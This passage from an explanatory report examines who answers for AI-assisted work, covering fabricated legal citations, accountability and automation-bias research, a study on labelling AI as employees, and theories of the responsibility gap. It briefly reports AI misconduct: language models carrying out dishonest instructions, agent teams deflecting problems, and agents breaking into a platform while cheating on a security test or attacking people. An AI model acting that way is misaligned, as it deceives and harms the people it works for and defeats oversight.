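Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited list. According to Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 at the end of 2025, so the list roughly tripled in just over nine months.

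Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 that involve lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 so far, and one without a date. Of the 587, 116 record a professional sanction. Among payments of more than a dollar, the median was $3,000, the same amount that each of the two Kansas lawyers who signed without reading was fined.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had made up, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record only a warning. The list does not show how often lawyers file false citations that nobody notices. It also has no category for signers who did not know AI was used, so it cannot show how often ignorance succeeds as an excuse.

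### Why most work is harder to check than a citation

Courts can be strict partly because citations are easy to check. Wilner discovered that a case was missing by typing its name into a database. If each search takes two minutes, a lawyer can confirm in less than an hour that all 27 cases in a brief exist. Reading them to see whether they support the argument takes longer, but the lawyer knows exactly what to read. Unlike the procurement manager, lawyers also have an opponent and a judge who may look up the same cases within days.

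Other errors take more work to find, even in court. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reported that ChatGPT had invented police testimony in an appeal. A lawyer would have to check the trial record to catch that. Someone approving an AI-written sales forecast or a large code change may have to redo much of the work to be sure it is correct.

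Another difference is that these lawyers got into trouble over things that AI had added, while the manager's memo was missing the penalty clause. A suspicious reader can look up a false citation, but the manager had nothing to look up. The equivalent in a brief would be an AI tool leaving out a real case that hurts the client's argument, which a lawyer could miss even after verifying every citation.

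The courts' approach would still count somewhat against the manager. Like the local lawyer in Kansas, she read the document in front of her but did not check it against its source, a single contract in a folder she could open. If reading the contract's forty pages carefully takes an hour and a half, a judge would probably think it reasonable to expect that before a two-year commitment. But a manager who has to approve thirty such contracts a week would need 45 hours just to read them.

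## Does making someone answerable lead them to check more carefully?

Courts punish lawyers who sign unchecked briefs partly in the hope that other lawyers will check theirs. Similarly, employers who name a responsible person usually hope that person will take more care over a decision if they expect to answer for it. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, mostly without AI. Being answerable can make people more careful, but it often has no effect and sometimes makes their judgement worse.

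### What kind of accountability helps

The standard review is Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgements, and compare them with participants who don't expect to. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reach a decision than about how it turns out.

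These conditions work by removing easier ways to satisfy the audience. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes three ways people respond. Those who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, tend to agree with it, which takes little effort. Those who have already committed themselves spend their effort defending what they did. Those who have not taken a position and don't know the audience's view have to anticipate objections, so they consider more sides of the question, and only they have much reason to look for a missing penalty clause.

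Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." Lerner and Tetlock (2003) set out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes it worse. A later review (Hall, 2015) lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

Laboratory results may also differ from what happens at work. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. An approver whose boss wants a contract signed by Friday faces similar pressure.

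The procurement manager always knew she might have to answer for the packaging contract. But the finance director questioned her because of how the contract had turned out, eight months after she signed it, when all she could do was defend herself. If she knew he mostly cared about price, she probably prepared for questions about price. She would have had a better reason to open the contract if he had regularly picked a few new deals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and asked how she had checked the terms.

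*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) uses the example of intelligence analysts to show how many choices are involved in making someone answerable. An agency can make analysts answer to equals or superiors, who may be collaborative or adversarial and whose views the analysts may or may not know in advance. A policy stating only that "the manager is accountable" doesn't specify any of these conditions.

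### Pilots, students and automated aids

In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA began to study automation bias. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

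The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

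In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether making people answerable reduces over-reliance on an automated aid. Students did a flight-simulation task with an imperfect aid. Some expected to justify their overall performance, and others a particular part of it, such as the accuracy of their decisions or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group expected to justify nothing. Students answerable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from over-reliance on the aid. This is probably the best evidence that answerability can improve how people check a machine's work, though the benefit depended on what they were answerable for.

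Professional pilots were harder to influence. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, put pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already be so used to answering for their flying that an experimenter can add little. However, those who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

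Later experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to extra errors, but these disappeared when students were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people work alongside an AI agent, half of whom expected to justify their strategy. The accountable people shared more resources with the agent, which is not the same as checking its work. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, and thought it unclear whether the older findings would carry over.

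One reason for doubt is that the students could check the aid by glancing at gauges on the same screen, while checking a summary of a forty-page contract takes an hour or more.

### Why people check good tools less

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems gets harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable. Modern tools fail rarely but unpredictably, so an overseer's checks almost always find no error.

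A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a summary contains a serious error with probability *e*, a check catches the error with probability *c*, and the check costs the approver *k* hours. If an error gets through, she suffers blame that she would give up *B* hours of her time to avoid. If blame is all she cares about, checking is worthwhile for her only when

*e* × *c* × *B* > *k*

Suppose a check takes the responsible person 1.5 hours and catches 80% of errors. If one summary in ten contains a serious error, she will check as long as avoiding the blame for an error is worth more than about 19 hours of her time. If the supplier reduces the error rate to one in a hundred, that threshold rises to about 188 hours, or nearly five working weeks. A bad contract may cost the company far more than those hours are worth, but she doesn't bear that loss herself.

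The same inequality explains why two similar people might behave very differently. If one summary in twenty is wrong and being blamed is as bad as losing 40 hours, a manager who catches 76% of errors should check everything, while one who catches 74% should check nothing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) derives a similar result from a fuller model in which institutions judge workers by outcomes. In that model, tiny differences in people's ability to verify AI's work can produce sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally delegate too much without any psychological bias.

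This is also a practical reason to follow Lerner and Tetlock's advice about process. If the manager has to answer only for errors that come to light, she has less reason to check as the tool improves. But if the finance director asks about one contract in ten regardless of how it turned out, the manager's chance of having to explain a missing check stays at 10% however good the tool gets.

The calculation leaves out pride and professional habit, which seem to have mattered to the pilots. It also assumes the approver knows how often the tool is wrong. The students in the NASA experiment thought their aid was less reliable than it was, but still followed it when their gauges contradicted it.

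### An experiment with "AI employees"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested something closer to the procurement manager's job. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

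About a week later, 857 of them completed an experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field saw the same documents but read different accounts of where the drafts came from. A third read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

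On average, the labels did not significantly change any of the main outcomes. The main accuracy score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. It averaged 0.48 with the "AI tool" label, and given the margin of error, the "AI employee" label is unlikely to have lowered it by more than 0.04. Managers missed more than half the errors whatever the label.

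The effects appeared among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. The table uses figures from the March 2026 draft to show what happened when the label changed from "AI tool" to "AI employee".

| Outcome | With "AI tool" label, firms with AI on charts | Change with "AI employee" label, same firms | Change, all managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | None |
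| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points | None |
| Asked for further review when this could cost them | 50% | +22 points | +2 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | −1 point |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +3 points |

Accuracy fell by about 16% of the starting score, and requests for review rose by about 44%. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a new version of the paper, published in July, also gives the 16% figure.

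Wiles explains the results by comparing AI with a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their own spreadsheet think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide that Steve did. Krass reports a similar case from a real office, where a manager said that when an AI agent called Kevin makes an error, colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake.

### How far to trust the subgroup

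A result that appears only in part of a sample needs extra caution, because researchers who divide people in enough ways will find some differences by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists the outcomes the team planned to measure but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team planned this comparison before seeing the data.

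The subgroup is also fairly small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 187 people, or just over 60 for each label. The difference between these managers and the rest is statistically strong for requests for review and reasonably strong for accuracy. For responsibility, it is significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the conventional 5%.

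No one randomly assigned companies to put AI on their charts, either. Those that do are more often large, and more often in technology or financial services. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could account for the pattern, and none reproduced it. Some other difference could still explain it, such as a habit at these companies of passing work around for review.

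The three descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier and had drafted the documents. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and his label did not reduce accuracy, so time on the team can't be the whole explanation. The experiment still cannot separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effect of who directed the AI, because managers in the "AI tool" group both directed the AI and approved its work, while those in the "AI employee" group only supervised.

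The extra requests for review could also mean that managers recognized when they needed help. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that the requests amount to "passing the buck". But managers in the experiment who asked for another review won extra raffle-style tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. Most had a good chance of having caught fewer than half. With the "AI employee" label, managers who had AI on their company's charts made the choice that fit their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. They did worse reviews, but they were also more likely to get help when they needed it. Whether that is good for a company depends on whether the second reviewer is more careful.

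Some accounts of the study leave out these limits. Rogelberg's article in Fortune presents the lower accuracy as a finding about managers in general. So does a summary from BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. The share of errors caught fell by about that much within the subgroup, but managers as a whole caught about as many errors under either label.

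The experiment has a more basic limit. It varied who had supposedly written the documents and measured whom managers held responsible, but it never varied whether the managers themselves would have to answer for the result. Wiles's recommendation that every AI agent have a human owner responsible for its mistakes sounds sensible, but the experiment did not test whether such an owner would catch more of them.

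### Delegating the dishonest part

Besides the problem of approvers reading carelessly, a directing user can hand an AI tool something he would rather not do himself. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. In their main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

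About 95% of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report, about three-quarters were honest. But when they could instead set the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were fully honest. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine explicitly to do it.

In other experiments, participants gave written instructions to human agents or to language models. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though participants did not always ask them to cheat more. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance with these instructions but usually did not eliminate it. Delegating to a compliant model therefore removes a check that a human subordinate can provide by refusing or by asking whether the boss really means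 it.

These findings concern the person who gives the instructions, and don't show that someone who later approves the work becomes less honest or less careful. They suggest that it matters what the person giving instructions has to answer for. A salesman who told his agent to "maximise bookings this quarter" can deny that he wanted it to mislead anyone, and can point to the logged instruction as evidence. That would be harder to deny if he had to answer for how the agent got the bookings.

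### When everyone assumes somebody else checked

In the *Lacey* case, lawyers at two firms each assumed that someone else had checked the citations. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. A second reviewer may therefore add less than a company expects. In a study published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues compared pairs of students with individuals on a simulated flight task. They reported that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had missed, and to follow its mistaken instructions.

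Something similar happens among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

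This experiment tested software, so it provides no direct evidence about people, but it is suggestive. An AI safety lead has no job or reputation to lose, so naming one must have helped for some reason other than fear of consequences, most likely because the agents now had clear instructions about whose task it was to look for problems. If naming a person works partly in the same way, the useful part may be telling her what to check.

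Companies often combine responsibility and a checking task in a single line of policy. "The manager is responsible for the contract" establishes who will be in trouble if it goes wrong. "The manager compares the summary with the contract before signing" gives her a task. A company could test them separately by giving some approvers only the first sentence, some only the second and some both, then counting how many planted errors each group found. It could also tell half the approvers in advance that someone would ask how they had checked. None of the experiments described here made that comparison with people approving AI's work. The closest is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, where students knew before they started that they would have to justify a particular aspect of their performance, which is much more than an approver learns from seeing their name in a signature box.

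## Is it fair to blame the named person for what they could not see?

Suppose the finance director gives the procurement manager a written warning over the penalty clause. She owed him an explanation because she signed the contract, but a warning implies that she also did something wrong.

### Knowledge and control

Aristotle excused people for what they did under force or through ignorance, and most philosophers still judge blame by two similar conditions. The control condition is that the person could have acted differently, and the knowledge condition is that she knew the relevant facts or should have known them.

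The manager seems to meet the control condition. Nobody forced her to sign, and the contract was in a folder she could open. But if she had thirty contracts to approve that week, she could have read any one of them but not all, so leaving this one unread was not in itself a failure. She would then be at fault only if she chose badly which ones to read. The memo gave her no reason to pick this contract, though its two-year term perhaps did.

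The knowledge condition is harder. The manager didn't know about the clause, but ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have found out, and philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for not knowing. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. On their view, the manager is innocent unless she decided not to open the contract while believing she should. George Sher thinks people can be to blame for missing what someone in their position should have noticed, even if it never crossed their minds.

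Rosen and Zimmerman's view would excuse many careless people, including the terms analyst if he never thought to check the summary. Courts come closer to Sher's view when they fine lawyers for citing fake cases they believed were real. By that standard, the manager deserves some blame for not checking an important contract, though much less than if she had known about the clause and signed anyway. The analyst deserves more blame than she does, because he was responsible for the contract's terms and knew that a machine had written the summary.

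### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines leave nobody who meets the two conditions. He called this the responsibility gap, and the argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
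3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would make its own choices, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft in a way that would matter to it. Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. An employer who applied his reasoning to contracts would have to stop using the AI tool, since naming a manager would not solve the problem.

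A person can be to blame for an AI system's mistakes even if they could not predict each one. In 2024, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that advised businesses on regulations, and it told some of them they could legally fire workers for reporting sexual harassment. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that nobody at City Hall wrote code telling it to give such answers. Fung (2026), in *AI dog collars*, replies that somebody at the supplier did write the model, and that people can measure how often a model makes mistakes, as they do with models that approve credit cards. The city could not have predicted which questions the chatbot would get wrong, but it could have estimated how many. A company that buys a summary tool could do the same. Knowing what kind of error to expect is usually enough to make someone responsible for taking precautions.

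Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would matter. People sometimes suffer harm that is nobody's fault, as in a landslide, and societies can compensate them without finding someone to blame.

The gap is most plausible for agents that nobody directs. Seán Boddy and colleagues write about such agents in *Charter of the AI Forest*, a forthcoming law article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). The article sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible owner. The idea came from teaching by Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School, who gives most of the examples below in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). The emergency-room example comes from Farrar.

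| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

Boddy and colleagues base their proposal on medieval English law, in particular the Charter of the Forest of 1217. Under that charter, officials checked that dogs living near the king's deer had three claws cut from a forefoot. An owner whose dog still had them paid three shillings, whether or not he was a bad owner. The proposed equivalent for owned AI agents is milder, a "digital collar" that identifies the responsible person or firm and what the agent can do. An ownerless agent would have to incorporate, rather like a company, and hold assets or insurance before it could use the open internet.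 They suggest that ownerless agents might choose to do this themselves, which seems optimistic.

Animal law can also make an owner pay without blaming him. The Future of Life Institute describes the traditional rule that a farmer whose pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens must pay for them, however tame the wolf had seemed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to make the keeper of a dangerous AI agent liable regardless of fault. It concedes that a user may not be able to tell that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random.

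There may be fewer true wolves than the table suggests. The agent that attacked the volunteer counts as a fox because its operator stayed hidden at first, but it did have an owner, whom a collar would have identified. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. This surprised the people who built them, but everyone knew whose agents they were. Weinstock worries more about a future with thousands of layers of agents, in which nobody can connect the harm to any person's instructions.

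Each tool used for the packaging contract had a supplier and a user who had given it a task, and dropping a clause is a well-known fault in summaries. So the responsibility gap does not explain why it is so hard to say who was to blame.

### Many hands

The older "problem of many hands" fits better. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Bovens' version concerned outsiders who cannot work out who did what. But even someone who knew everything might find that no single person had done enough to deserve the blame.

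Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Different people caused the faults in its software, design, testing and use in hospitals. Nissenbaum also criticised the habit of blaming the computer, and software firms that claimed ownership of their products but refused liability for them.

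The packaging contract has the same structure. The analyst didn't check the summary against the contract, and the manager didn't open the contract. Whoever set her workload left her little time to read. The company had no rule about labelling AI summaries, and the supplier sold a tool that it knew could drop details. Each lapse is modest, and each person could expect someone else to catch the problem.

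AI still makes the problem of many hands worse. If a human junior had skimmed the contract and left out the penalty, he would have been careless and would have deserved a fair share of the blame. A summary tool that makes the same omission cannot take that share. The analyst may deserve some of it for trusting the tool, but perhaps not all, so a small responsibility gap may remain.

Philosophers describe the result in opposite ways. Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many. Giessler (2026) presents Luciano Floridi's idea of "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone is responsible but "just not enough". A paper in *Digital Society* describes a similar "responsibility cascade". In this cascade, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), some of the moral responsibility is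 lost at each step of an AI workflow.

The images of evaporation and leaking are a little misleading here, because the analyst's duty to check the summary was as strong with two agents after him as with none. Only the knowledge that nobody had checked faded along the way. Several small lapses can produce a large invoice, so blame doesn't have to add up to the size of the loss, and it is a mistake to look for one person whose fault is equally large.

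Thompson proposed judging each official by what he or she did, without automatically blaming the person at the top or spreading the blame over everyone. He also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly notes that tort law has long been able to divide liability among several parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) goes further and calculates shares from records of what an agent did. In one of its examples, the end user's share is negligible unless she had authorised the action beforehand or someone had told her of the risk. That would favour the manager, but her part in causing a loss is only one of the things that determine how much blame she deserves.

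### Fault at an earlier stage

Perhaps the manager's real mistake was to accept a way of working that she could not supervise. Similarly, when a drunk driver cannot brake in time, people blame him for drinking. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view, giving the end user "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". In *New open-access article*, Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) also looks at the arrangement as a whole, classifying uses of language models from delegation to "moral abdication" according to the user's judgement and epistemic control (roughly, how well she can tell what is true).

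But a drunk driver knows that he is drinking. The manager knew that an agent had written her memo, and she can fairly be blamed for relying on it without asking what it had read. She did not know that a machine had written the page under her colleague's name, so she never chose to leave that machine's work unsupervised.

The manager was not entirely free to refuse the arrangement. The company supplied the tools and set the workload, and a manager who approved only what she could inspect in full would soon lose her job.

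Blame can also depend on luck. If fifty managers accept the same arrangement and one of them misses a penalty clause, all fifty made the same earlier mistake by accepting it. It would be odd to warn only the manager whose oversight led to a charge. An employer that took this argument seriously would change the arrangement for all fifty and ask who designed it.

### Explaining without being to blame

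Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps. AI can make it harder to find someone who deserves blame, someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects, an official who can account for it in public, or someone who takes active responsibility for preventing harm. Closing one gap does not necessarily close the others. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, because there are several ways to hold people responsible, and we can ask for their reasons even when we cannot blame them.

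This explains why the finance director may question the manager before he knows whether she did anything wrong. It is the best of the replies, but it has two weaknesses.

An explanation requires knowledge too, so a person can owe one that she is unable to give. The manager could say why she signed, but not why the memo left out the penalty until somebody traced the omission to the summary. If nobody had kept the summary, she might never have been able to explain the omission.

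Employers also tend not to separate explaining a decision from taking the blame for it. If the manager answers honestly and gets a warning and a smaller budget, the philosophical distinction between the two is little comfort. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that people who want someone punished for harm done by robots may find no suitable target, and may settle for an unsuitable one. A person whose job is to explain AI-assisted decisions is a convenient target.

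### Volunteering to answer

People can take on new obligations, as when they make a promise. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022) rejects that proposal and defends a weaker one, in which people can make themselves *answerable* for harm done by AI, even after the harm has happened.

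A head of procurement who says "this was my department, and I will find out what happened" is doing something of this kind, and most people would admire her for it. It is less clear that a manager takes responsibility in this way by having her name in a signature box. Promises bind people who make them freely and with some idea of what they involve. If the company fills in her name automatically, or she would lose her job by objecting, she has taken on very little voluntarily. Volunteering also doesn't give her knowledge she lacked. Even on Kiener's account, taking responsibility would make her answerable but would not in itself make her blameworthy.

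### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

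One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room, but the operators still took much of the blame.

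The manager's memo was rather like that light, because it described the summary and she took it to describe the contract. She had more control than the operators did, though, since she was not in an emergency and could have checked by opening a file. A warning for failing to check would be defensible. But she would become a crumple zone if the company held her responsible for the entire loss and left the workload and the unlabelled summaries as they were.

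Suppliers can use contracts to make users take the blame for failures they had little control over. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, the user is responsible for the output, however much the agent did alone.

Elish supported her claim with case histories, which cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. There are also counterexamples, such as the Kansas patent case. The judge looked at what each of the five lawyers had done, fined four of them different amounts and did not fine the fifth, a junior colleague.

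### Experiments on who gets the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign blame when they are not told who made a mistake. In four studies, English-speaking participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error but had not established which member made it. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on one particular human. Some imagined being that human, while others judged a stranger.

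| Study | People in study | Whom they judged | Error | Human's score with human teammate | Human's score with AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | A stranger | Falsified client finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| 2 | (same study) | A stranger | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | Loans that clients could not repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
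| 4 | 601 | A stranger | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
| 4 | (same study) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

The human's share was between 7 and 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI system. (The paper's overview gives the largest gap as 14 points, but 13 fits the average the paper reports for that study.) The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Participants still assigned themselves a smaller share than they assigned strangers, so the manager and the finance director would probably disagree about her share.

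Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the AI less because they see it as less free to act. In the second study, ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but that did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

These results only partly support Elish's claim. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly commit to their analysis beforehand), and the participants were imagining a bank rather than working in one. The scale also left out the employer and the AI supplier, so someone who thought the bank had designed a bad process still had to blame one of the teammates.

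It is also hard to say what the fair answer would have been. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the sensible response, since the story gave no reason to suspect either member. That is reasonable for two people, but someone who believes that software can't be responsible for anything might give the human all 100 points because there was nobody else to give them to. Answers varied more when the teammate was AI, which suggests that people disagreed about what the question meant as well as about whom to blame. In the first study, the average participant with an AI teammate still took slightly less than half the responsibility.

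Lay opinions like these matter outside the laboratory because, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out, legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common sense.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. Each had used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The doctors could overrule their systems and made the final decision. Workers in the management group were expected to follow their systems' schedules or recommendations. One of them, a recruiting director, said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

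The five finance workers were in the most awkward position. Software approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to tell the customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one. Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could offer the other little more than an apology. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. They thought the software had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but they had few ways to give that feedback to the system.

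Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has passed to an AI system. The bankers knew that a machine had decided but could not change the decision, so they failed the control condition. The procurement manager could have refused the contract but did not know what was in it, which raises doubts about whether she met the knowledge condition. An organisation could fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

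The study had 16 participants, so it cannot show how common these arrangements are, and most of the differences between the groups could be due to industry. It found that workers had to explain the software's decisions, but did not find that anyone punished them for those decisions. However, SmarterArticles reports a similar pattern in a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employers expected staff to justify and defend AI decisions they had not made.

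### Why the studies seem to disagree

In the organisation-chart experiment, Wiles and colleagues found that some managers took less responsibility when the AI was labelled an employee rather than a tool. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because people may hold a human most responsible when she works with a tool, less when she works with something presented as an AI colleague, and least when she works with another person.

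The managers in the organisation-chart experiment had just reviewed the documents, and they could assign some of the responsibility to others as well as to themselves and the AI.

Another possible reason is timing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that using AI makes people feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Nyilasy's participants looked for someone to hold responsible after hearing about the harm. An approver could therefore feel less responsible than usual when she signs and receive more blame than usual when something goes wrong. Neither experiment followed the same people from approving a decision to being blamed for it, so nobody yet knows how often that happens.

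## Which working practices help an approver answer for AI-assisted work?

An employer can't control how others assign blame after a bad contract, but it can change what the manager knows before she signs. Organisations have tried letting only humans certify work, asking authors to show that they understand it, adding a senior reviewer, and relaxing the review once a system has a good record. Such practices help if they improve at least one of the four conditions for answering for a decision: the approver can find out what AI produced, she has the time and skill to judge it, she can refuse it, and the consequences fall on someone who could have acted differently.

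### Only a human may sign

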